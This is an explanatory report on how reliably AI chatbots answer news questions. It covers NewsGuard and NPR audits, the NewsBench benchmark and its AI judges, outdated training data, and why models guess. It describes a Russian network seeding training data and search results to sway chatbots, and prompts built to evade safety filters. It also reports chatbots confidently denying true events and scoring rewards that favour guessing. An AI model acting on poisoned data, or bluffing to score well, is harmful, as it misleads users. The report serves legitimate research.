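Sadeghi and Blachez's March 2025 audit found that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Seven cited its articles directly, according to Gizmodo. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed article in a Harvard journal, reports a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each prompt four times in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Links to the network appeared in 34 answers, but only four used them to support a falsehood.

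Differences in method help explain the gap between 33% and 5%. The researchers tested four chatbots instead of ten, took only five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard, and counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and of counting some answers as false even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard generally responds to failed replications by saying that chatbots and search results change within weeks, as developers adjust their models and fact-checks appear. Its later results support this. In March, the chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims or failed to respond 52% of the time. In May, when NewsGuard again tested only claims from that network, the share was 24%, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). However, the researchers'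 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, so their 5% estimate is no more precise than NewsGuard's.

The researchers also dispute the explanation, finding little evidence that anyone has successfully "groomed" the models. Nearly all the Pravda links came up in answers to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers attribute the links to "data voids", topics on which little reliable information exists. The two explanations overlap, because a fabricated quotation creates its own data void when nobody else has written about an event that didn't happen, and the researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. The distinction matters mostly for the remedy. If data voids are the main problem, news organisations and fact-checkers can help by filling them, and blocking one network of sites will do less.

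The network could also reach chatbots through their training data, and once a model is trained, its developer can't undo this simply by blocking a website. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics unit, DFRLab, looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network's sites give crawlers a full directory of their pages, which makes the pages easy to copy.

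DFRLab expects this material to skew future models' answers, but its tests show that being in the archive is not enough to cause this. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. DFRLab then tried the same with another Russian disinformation site that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the model did not reproduce its text. Most Pravda pages are newer than the model's training data, so DFRLab could not test them. For now, there is much stronger evidence that the network affects answers through search than through training data.

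### Chatbots against search engines

Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a rumour will probably type it into a search engine, which may also return the hoax. The American public broadcaster NPR compared chatbots with search engines in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published on 30 August 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-checks. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each narrative, but no malign one. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

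NPR checked three things in each chatbot answer: whether it opened with a correct reply or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer as a debunk if it did all three, a complete failure if it did none, and "muddled" otherwise. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically.

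The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. By Abu-Fadel's counts, they failed completely in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

NPR collected 62 of the AI summaries that appear above search results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. The summaries debunked the narrative most of the time, but less often than the chatbots did, and they failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually got them right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk the claim. Microsoft has since stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent it.

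The standard for search results was generous. A page with nine links to the hoax and one to a correction would pass, although a hurried reader might open one of the links to the hoax. So the chatbots' advantage over search may be larger in practice than the failure rates of 7% and 15% suggest. But Yandex, which few Americans use, may have raised the failure rate for search, since many of the narratives were Russian. All the percentages are based on the same 15 narratives, a small number for comparing ten products.

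The "muddled" answers explain much of the difference between NPR's 7% and NewsGuard's 28%. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, when it actually came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Under NewsGuard's rules, this answer would probably count as misinformation, because it repeats the claim with only a warning. NPR left such answers out of its comparison with search engines. If it had counted every answer that fell short of debunking the claim as a failure, the chatbots' failure rate would have been about 25%.

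The remaining differences mostly favoured the chatbots in NPR's test. It had no malign prompts and left out Perplexity and Pi, which had done worst in August 2025. Some of the narratives were also seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond. Google still objected that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

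### Hoaxes as test questions

Google's objection about rare questions applies to NewsGuard's audits too, since few people ask about a fabricated quotation from the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Chatbots repeated the selected hoaxes 35% of the time, a rate that would apply to ordinary use only if people asked about nothing else. The rate still matters because the people who do ask have often just seen the hoax and want to know if it is true.

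Every claim in the audits is false, so a chatbot could get a perfect score by rejecting every claim. In the EBU review, Gemini was excessively doubtful about the stranded NASA astronauts, and that kind of doubt would improve its score with NewsGuard. NewsGuard could detect this habit by including a few true but surprising claims among the ten, but its method doesn't include any.

The neutral and leading prompts test whether a chatbot misleads people, while the malign prompts test whether people can misuse it. A chatbot that wrote propaganda whenever asked but never misled sincere users would repeat false claims in 33% of its answers, the same rate as one that refused every propaganda request but misled half the sincere users. NewsGuard defends the malign prompts by saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test for misuse, but readers who want to know whether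 to trust an answer need separate results for the other 20 prompts.

Ten claims is also a very small sample. If six of the eleven chatbots repeat one well-made hoax in response to all three prompts, that hoax alone adds more than five percentage points to the month's average, which can be half the difference between a good month and a bad one.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because high error rates help sell several of its products. It sells custom testing to AI companies and licenses its catalogue of false claims to them. On the page that presents its monthly audits, it advertises that its testing reduces failures "by two thirds or more". It also runs a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which draws only on sources it rates as reliable, and promotes it by citing the 35% figure for competing chatbots.

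Outsiders can check the individual hoaxes NewsGuard describes, such as the cargo plane, but the overall rates are harder to check because NewsGuard shares prompts with researchers only on request and readers have to register to download the full reports. The best outside support comes from Wack, who has tested some of the same chatbots on similar claims and, according to NPR, found a similar range of failure rates.

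## NewsBench and its AI judges

NewsGuard's analysts read every answer themselves, so each of their audits covers only about 300 answers. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, used AI judges to grade about 12,500 answers on politics and current events. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and gives results for models available on 10 May 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest on factuality, with no false claims in 91% of its answers, and Grok 4.3 scored lowest, with no false claims in 57%. Both figures come from an AI judge whose verdicts differed from those of human experts on about a quarter of the claims in a trial, though the experts often disagreed with each other too.

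### Prompts, experts and judges

Forum AI gave each of four models 3,135 prompts. It took 1,500 of them from Reddit, social media and other forums and kept the users' wording. Experts wrote another 750 to probe rare but important weaknesses. The remaining 885 are synthetic and fill gaps, for example by supplying the politically opposite version of an existing prompt. About a third of the prompts concern current events, and Forum AI replaces roughly 500 a month. The other two-thirds stay the same, and some of them, such as a question about what form of government the United States has, are hardly news questions.

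The models answered through their APIs, with web search available and reasoning effort set high. Forum AI instructed them to be accurate and concise and to say when they were uncertain. People who use a free app with its default settings may get less careful answers.

Senior journalists, intelligence professionals, policy experts and former officials explained in interviews how they judge political information, and Forum AI turned their explanations into written standards. Specialists, such as a reporter with decades on one beat, then used the standards to mark chatbot answers, and the senior experts settled disagreements. This produced about 2,500 labelled items. Forum AI used some of them to adjust its AI judges until their verdicts stopped getting closer to the experts', and set others aside for a final test.

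### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a wrong date, so NewsBench's factuality judge checks claims one at a time. FActScore (2023) had already done this for biographies written by language models, splitting them into single facts and comparing each with Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) checked such facts with Google searches, and VeriScore (2024) left out unverifiable statements.

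A model first lists every claim in the answer that might be checkable. It deliberately lists too many, and a filter keeps only the claims that meet four criteria:

- the claim makes sense without the rest of the answer;
- it is specific enough for someone to verify;
- it makes a single assertion;
- it keeps the meaning of the original, with nothing added or left out.

Suppose that on Wednesday evening a chatbot answers the earthquake question from the first section with "The agency has counted at least 1,150 dead and 3,000 injured, and the response has been impressive." A usable claim has to name the agency and the earthquake, and the deaths and injuries have to be separate claims. The remark about the response is too vague to keep. A claim that exactly 1,150 people died would fail the last criterion because it omits "at least".

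The judge, which combines GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, then decides whether each remaining claim is true. It receives the user's prompt, the whole answer and its date, and it can search the web. As in the EBU review, later events don't count against an answer.

The experts whose labels the judge was meant to imitate had the same information. Their instructions were to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous or disputed claims true. An uncited claim can therefore be marked true, although it would lower an answer's citation recall.

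### How the four models did

| Model | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Share of claims judged false | Source quality (0–100) | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% | 74.3 | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% | 78.8 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% | 81.5 | 82.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% | 73.7 | 70.1% |

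The judge accepted more than 95% of each model's claims, but one false claim fails an answer, and an answer with more claims has more chances to contain one. Grok was the weakest model on whole answers, but Claude had a higher share of false claims than Grok. Wilde and colleagues nevertheless call Grok the weakest model on every dimension.

Some errors are much more serious than others. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the post that launched the benchmark, Gemini said that health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act were rising by 65–67% in Arkansas, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to the congressman Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier, while NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Other answers failed because a share price was a few dollars off or a market date was wrong by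 a day. The EBU's journalists could have marked errors like these as minor, but NewsBench has no such category.

Chatbots did worse on current stories, as they did in the EBU review. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Forum AI found errors in 44% of answers on breaking news and 26% of answers to "evergreen" questions, which stay in the test from month to month.

Claude ranked first on source quality and third on factuality, while GPT-5.5 ranked first on factuality and third on source quality. The two rankings can differ because the source score depends on what kind of outlet a chatbot cites, such as a government body or a shop, and not on whether the cited page supports the claim.

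Forum AI told the press that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain factual errors. The published results don't show this. They give one average per model, and Grok had both the lowest source score and the most failed answers. To support its claim, Forum AI would have to compare well-sourced and badly sourced answers from the same model.

### How reliable the factuality judge is

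To test the judge, Forum AI had at least two specialists independently label each of about 300 claims. Their inter-rater agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.39. If they marked about a fifth of the claims false, they agreed on roughly 80% of them, compared with the 68% expected by chance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the method, sets the minimum acceptable agreement at 0.67. The specialists reached 0.72 on neutrality and 0.83 on types of source.

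The experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. Wilde and colleagues found that most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that most countries openly regard the structure of the UN Security Council as seriously lacking in legitimacy. Two fact-checkers can find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amount to "most" countries. The senior experts decided such cases, and their decisions became the answer key for the judge.

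The judge's main score against this key is a macro F1 of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for false claims and one for true claims. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For false claims, precision is the share of the judge's "false" verdicts that match the experts', and recall is the share of the claims the experts called false that the judge also called false. Weighting the average by the number of claims of each kind raises it to 0.75, because true claims are more common and the judge scores higher on them. Goldfarb and colleagues treat anything above 0.70 as a pass, so the judge passes on the weighted average and just misses on the plain one.

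Overall, the factuality judge agreed with the answer key on 74% of claims. A judge that accepted every claim would have done at least as well, since most were true, but it would never have found an error. Macro F1 is the more useful measure because such a judge would have scored only about 0.44 on it. Forum AI advertises 86% agreement between its judges and the experts, which matches the neutrality judge's result but is well above the factuality judge's. The company also describes all the answers in the main test as "expert-judged", although AI judges marked them.

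When the judge was wrong, it had usually rejected a true claim. The published averages imply that it caught about three-quarters of the false claims but rejected about 27% of the claims the experts had accepted. About half of its "false" verdicts therefore contradicted the experts.

The judge can't have made false alarms that often in the main test, because it rejected only 0.85–4.30% of each model's claims. The trial claims may have been unusually difficult, partly because Forum AI deliberately included more false ones than chatbots normally produce. Wilde and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers is unknown.

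The judge rejected 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims, so it can't have wrongly rejected more than that. If it wrongly rejected a similarly small share of the other models' claims, most of the claims it rejected in their answers were false.

But the judge may not have been equally careful with every model's answers, because GPT-5.5 is part of it. A model may be more likely to accept its own wording, or may repeat its earlier web search and find the same misleading page. Forum AI tested the judge on answers from several developers' models but did not publish its accuracy for each. The other judges show no sign of such favouritism. GPT-5.4 judged political lean and found the most lopsided results in GPT-5.5, and the neutrality judge, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked Gemini slightly above Claude. Favouritism would also have to be strong to explain the whole difference between 0.85% and 3–4%. GPT-5.5 was probably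 the most accurate of the four, but its lead could be smaller than the table suggests.

Wilde and colleagues defend the judge with a review of more than 200 claims that it had called false and the experts had called true. Senior fact-checkers found that 60% of the judge's verdicts on these claims were correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. One answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The judge was right to call this false, and the experts had probably read the claim too generously. After adding the "false" verdicts that the experts had agreed with from the start, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. The trial results would put the share nearer 80%.

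The 60% includes ambiguous claims, though, which the benchmark's standard requires the judge to accept, so a verdict counted as defensible can still break that rule. The review also covered only claims that the judge had rejected, so it could not find false claims that the judge had accepted. The judge can separate a model with very few errors from one with many, but a reader who wants to know whether a particular claim is false would have to check the evidence again.

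### Scoring the sources

To assess source quality, another judge sorts each citation into one of six categories: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags outlets where state control compromises editorial independence. A formula based on the experts' advice turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100. Answers without sources get no score, so they don't lower a model's average. Forum AI plans to deduct points for invented sources but does not yet do so, so a made-up journal article could still earn the same score as a real one.

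This judge recognises types of source well, with a weighted F1 of 0.81, and state-controlled outlets even better (0.97). Its scores for whole answers are less exact. Goldfarb and colleagues found that they differed from the experts' scores by 12.8 points on average, more than the 7.8 points that separate Claude from Grok in the main results. Averaging over thousands of answers should remove most of the random error, but not a tendency to overrate one kind of source.

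Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to write their own scoring rules without the experts' standards. Agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79 for the judge that had the standards, 0.30 for Codex and 0.03, barely above chance, for Claude Code. They take this as evidence that a capable model can't replace expert guidance. But "bad" covered every source the experts had classed as commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its field of competence, and the agents weren't given that definition. The experiment shows that a judge has to be given the rules, but it doesn't show that only experts could have written good ones.

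The list of state-controlled outlets is partly a matter of opinion. Few people would object to including Russia's RT or China's Xinhua. Forum AI exempts state-funded broadcasters that it considers editorially independent, such as the BBC and Deutsche Welle. Wilde and colleagues name the Qatari network Al Jazeera as state-controlled, but Goldfarb and colleagues leave it out of their examples.

State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* has classified the network as state-controlled every year since 2022 and cites outside estimates that Qatar provides more than 90% of its funding. Nieman Lab reported that the US Justice Department called the network an agent of the Qatari government when ordering its social media division to register as a foreign agent. Al Jazeera describes itself as independent and funded "in part" by Qatar. AllSides, which rates the political leanings of news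 outlets, calls the situation "more nuanced" than state control.

The decision could change the results considerably, because chatbots often cite Al Jazeera. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that works with Forum AI, asked three chatbots about the conflicts in Gaza, Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait. It reported in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that they cited Al Jazeera more than any other source except Wikipedia and the website of the US Congress. FDD counts the network as state-aligned but accepts that such labels need "a measure of judgment". In NewsBench, 35% of answers to foreign policy prompts cited at least one state-controlled outlet. Forum AI has not published the figure with Al Jazeera excluded.

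### Neutrality by unpublished rules

The neutrality judge first sorts prompts by type, because a fair answer to a factual question differs from a fair answer to a request for one side's arguments. A chatbot passes if it argues a position when asked to and fails if it refuses. If a prompt contains a loaded premise, the chatbot has to correct it without becoming biased in the other direction.

Forum AI tested this with two opposite statements, one that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. GPT-5.5 agreed with whichever statement it was given, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Both models failed both prompts, while Claude and Gemini passed.

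Wilde and colleagues describe some of these principles but keep the full decision rules secret. They admit that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. Outsiders can dispute the published examples, but without the full rules they can't tell why any other answer failed or how slightly different rules would change the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own political bias tests, which define fairness differently.

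When an answer fails, another judge decides whether it leans left, leans right or has no clear direction. Left-leaning failures outnumbered right-leaning ones by 15.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, 12.7 to 1 for Claude and 4.9 to 1 for Gemini, while Grok's leaned right by 4.2 to 1. The exact ratios are uncertain. GPT-5.5 failed the neutrality test about 790 times, so its ratio implies fewer than 50 right-leaning answers, and a few dozen wrong verdicts could change the ratio a great deal. The experts' agreement on direction was also only 0.65, just below Forum AI's minimum. The overall direction of each model's failures is much more reliable, since random errors would tend to make the left and right counts more equal.

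### The 90% figure for election answers

NewsBench became known mainly for its finding on the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a reprint of a May Bloomberg story, quotes Forum AI as saying that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error, and the rate for Grok was almost 52%.

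The 90% includes every answer that failed in at least one of the three ways. The judge marked a claim as false in 36% of the election answers, so about 54% (90% minus 36%) failed without any claim marked as false. A correct and balanced answer with one link to China's *Global Times* would be among them.

The 90% total is hard to explain. Across all topics, about 30% of answers had a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer failed in more than one way, these add up to less than 70%. Election answers may have been far less neutral than the rest. The count may also include other kinds of poor source, since more than 45% of all answers cited a commercial one, such as a retailer or an investment bank. However, the only poor sources that Forum AI's launch post mentions in defining the 90% are state-controlled outlets,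 and it gives no breakdown.

The States United Democracy Center, an American organisation that works on election integrity, found a similar contrast in its own test. ChatGPT's rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% in the autumn of 2025 to 0% that winter, but it gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of queries about races for governor. Either result could truthfully be reported on its own. For NewsBench, the 36% is the relevant figure for how often an election answer contained a factual error, subject to the reservations about the judge.

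### Forum AI's commercial interest

Campbell Brown, a former television news anchor who ran news partnerships at Meta, co-founded Forum AI and says that AI companies are otherwise "grading their own homework". But some of these companies are potential customers of Forum AI. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that it charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems and supplies developers with training data for sensitive questions. Bad results for chatbots make both services easier to sell. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with all four of the tested chatbots but was not tested itself. Some of the experts are paid, and others own shares in Forum AI.

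None of this shows that Forum AI skewed the results, and it has published figures that reflect badly on its own judge, including the 0.39. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because Forum AI keeps the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to answer them. That precaution is sensible, but it also makes it hard for developers to contest a bad score. Anthropic said in response to the results that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

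## Answers from memory and the effect of generic training data

Forum AI gave every model in NewsBench access to web search, but a chatbot that can search may still answer from memory. On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

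### Chatbots that can search but don't

The model behind ChatGPT had a knowledge cut-off of September 2024, so it had no record of the raid. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the first answer on a failure to search. Marcus got better answers within a couple of hours and suspected a quick patch. It is unclear from these accounts whether Claude and Google's chatbot searched, but they could hardly have confirmed from memory an event that was only hours old.

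Searching takes computing power and slows the answer down, so chatbots don't do it for every question. The companies don't disclose how their automated routing systems decide when to search. *Wired*'s question may have looked like one that training data could answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates when models' training data really ends, warns that models can fail to recognize that a question is time-sensitive if it doesn't mention a date. But Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted fewer resources to it.

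Both chatbots treated a true premise as false. Rejecting unlikely claims helps a chatbot in NewsGuard's audits, but it misleads people when something unlikely has just happened. CJR calls Perplexity's reply technically accurate because it added that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". This is generous, since the reply also denied outright that the United States had invaded and captured him.

*Wired* described the denials as "expected behavior" for models with a cut-off. CJR considers them a product defect because the companies advertise live search. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have answered accurately by saying that its information ended in September 2024.

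Chatbots can search the web and still give outdated answers. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) describes one reporter's test of four chatbots. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts but presented the reports as speculative. When the reporter asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT called it fictitious and said that Donald Trump was not the sitting president. Republic World gives 31 August 2025 as the training cut-off of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time. If the reporter was using that model, its answer was out of date even though its training data covered the first seven months of Trump's second term.

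### Old facts outnumber new ones

A model may be out of date even on events before its knowledge cut-off, because a generic training mix usually contains far more text from earlier years. Suppose a developer trains a model on web pages collected up to the end of 2025. Those pages would include twelve years of text naming Francis as Pope and less than eight months of text naming Leo XIV. Training generally gives the model no explicit sign of when each page was written.

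To measure the effect, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then checked which month's versions each model predicted best, using a measure called perplexity (unrelated to the chatbot of the same name), where a lower value means better prediction. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cut-off. For the RedPajama models it fell in mid-2019, although their training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text that Cheng and colleagues matched in that data came from versions older than 2023.

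They found two causes. The first is that new releases of the Common Crawl web archive contain a lot of old text, including copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. The second is that the programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies with small differences, such as in spacing or citation numbers, so several old versions of a page can remain in the data alongside a single new one.

One of their comparisons comes close to an experiment on the training mix. The Pile, a training dataset, contains three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, and models trained on it had an effective cut-off of March 2020. A model trained on the Pile without the extra copies had an earlier effective cut-off. The newest text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from that text's share of the training data.

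Most sentences on a Wikipedia page stay the same from year to year, so the 80% figure does not mean that 80% of the facts were out of date. For *New York Times* articles from 2016 to 2020, the models' effective cut-offs did match the stated ones, presumably because newspapers rarely rewrite an article after publication. But an article that names a minister stays in the training data after the minister resigns, so a model that predicts the latest articles well can still answer from an older one.

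In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables and compared models' replies with the correct answers for each year. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Replies from Llama 2, a Meta model with a cut-off of September 2022, were closer to the answers for 2019 than to those for any other year.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2, training it further on a small set of questions with their 2022 answers. This raised its score for 2022 on other questions by up to 62%. Those questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model could not have learned their answers from the examples and must already have stored many of the newer facts without using them. Including the year and a few examples in the prompt also helped, though less. Fine-tuning towards 2010 raised the score for that year to 2.8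 times its original level.

An outdated answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the current fact. The lag may be smaller in today's models, since Zhao and colleagues tested models from early 2024 or earlier and chose questions whose answers kept changing.

### Updating a model with newer text

Developers could keep a model current by training it on new text every month, but a model trained only on new text loses some of what it learned from older text. *LLMLagBench* cites this risk and the cost as reasons why major updates are rare. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper and safer way to update models. They used 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, training models on the first release and then updating them one month at a time. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), which is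 small by current standards.

On older pages from news sites, a model updated only with new text had a perplexity about 7% higher than one trained on all the months together. Li and colleagues removed this gap by drawing half of each update from earlier months and shrinking the adjustments over time, without making the model worse at predicting the current month's news. When they gave every month an equal share, so that the newest month eventually made up less than 1% of an update, the model did slightly worse on current news. The half-and-half method roughly matched retraining from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computing.

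Keeping old text in the training data made the models worse on fast-changing subjects, such as programming questions on Stack Overflow, and better on stable ones, such as mathematics. Regardless of how they were updated, the models had a perplexity about 10% higher on news from months after their training data ended.

All these results are about how well models predict text. Li and colleagues found it difficult to design tests with right and wrong answers that gave a clear signal for models this size, so a 7% rise in perplexity can't be converted into a number of wrong answers about the news.

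Fine-tuning a model on new facts is cheaper, but it can make the model less accurate on facts it learned earlier. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt. If every answer was wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted the other facts into highly, maybe and weakly known, according to how reliably the model got them right. Then they fine-tuned the model on different selections of facts and tested it on new questions.

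| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, training stopped early | Accuracy, full training | Accuracy on highly known facts, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Full training went through the examples 50 times, while early stopping ended training after five to ten. After full training on unknown facts, the model failed on almost half the questions it had previously answered reliably.

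The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, it had picked up few of them, and removing them from the examples made almost no difference to its accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern in a formula that accounts for 86% of the variation in their results:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of all the examples that are known facts the model has learned, and U is the share that are unknown facts it has learned. If half the examples are unknown, the formula gives about 41% when the model has learned only the known half and about 36% when it has learned everything.

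Gekhman and colleagues conclude that learning new facts this way makes a model more prone to hallucinate. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) repeats their experiment and interprets the effect as forgetting. The fall to 55.8% on highly known facts fits that explanation well. If it is right, mixing familiar facts into the training examples might prevent much of the forgetting, as mixing in old pages did for Li and colleagues.

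Either way, the finding is a problem for news questions, because news consists largely of facts that a model doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing examples that Llama 2 could already sometimes get right, but that isn't possible with the day's news.

### Rare facts and the incentive to guess

Some facts appear so rarely in the training data that a model has little chance of learning them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model tends to make something up when asked about them, even if everything in its training data is true.

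Kalai and colleagues start with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Their test has equal numbers of true statements and random errors, and the model accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least about twice its error rate on this test. The exact bound is lower, but only slightly when there are many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are realistic. For a birthday that the training data never mentions, the model can do no better than a coin toss, so it gets half the test wrong. Twice 50% is 100%, so nearly every such birthday it generates will be false.

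A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many are missing altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model, which has learned only to predict text, should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. News also contains many details that appear only once. Thousands of pages might give the death toll of the invented earthquake from the first section, while only one names the official who announced Monday's count. However, the proof covers only arbitrary facts, and models can often infer news details from context.

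After this stage, developers train the model further and could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for such an answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by declining. If each wrong answer also lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so declining would be better.

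OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, which Oumi also used to test Google's AI Overviews. The last column of the table shows what each model would score per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

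o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Under the same grading, ChatGPT would have scored no better for saying it had no information after September 2024 than it did for denying Maduro's capture.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty in their instructions. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), so a model told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident would lose nine points for a mistake. At exactly 90% confidence, guessing and declining to answer have the same expected score.

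Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful must still either guess or decline to answer. The Stanford test's grading rewarded guessing in the same way on questions without answer options.

Kalai and colleagues make a stronger case that the incentive exists than for how much it affects models. They did not train the same model under two scoring rules, and gpt-5-thinking-mini differs from o4-mini in more than how readily it declines to answer. Developers also choose which scores to train for, so the problem is not due to the benchmarks alone. Three of the paper's four researchers work at OpenAI.

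### Newspapers in the training mix

Another possible remedy is to include more journalism in the training data. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) tests what newspapers and books contribute to Norwegian language models. Norwegian publishers had demanded payment for the use of their material, and the government asked the National Library for evidence to base a compensation scheme on. The library and two universities trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each.

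Their basic mix had 40 billion words, mostly from the web, Wikipedia, official reports and works out of copyright. The extended mix had 82 billion words. It added newspapers and books controlled by publishers, along with more foreign-language text to keep the languages in proportion. The researchers trained models on both mixes for the same number of steps. They also trained the basic model further on nine selections of the publishers' material, such as newspapers alone or fiction alone.

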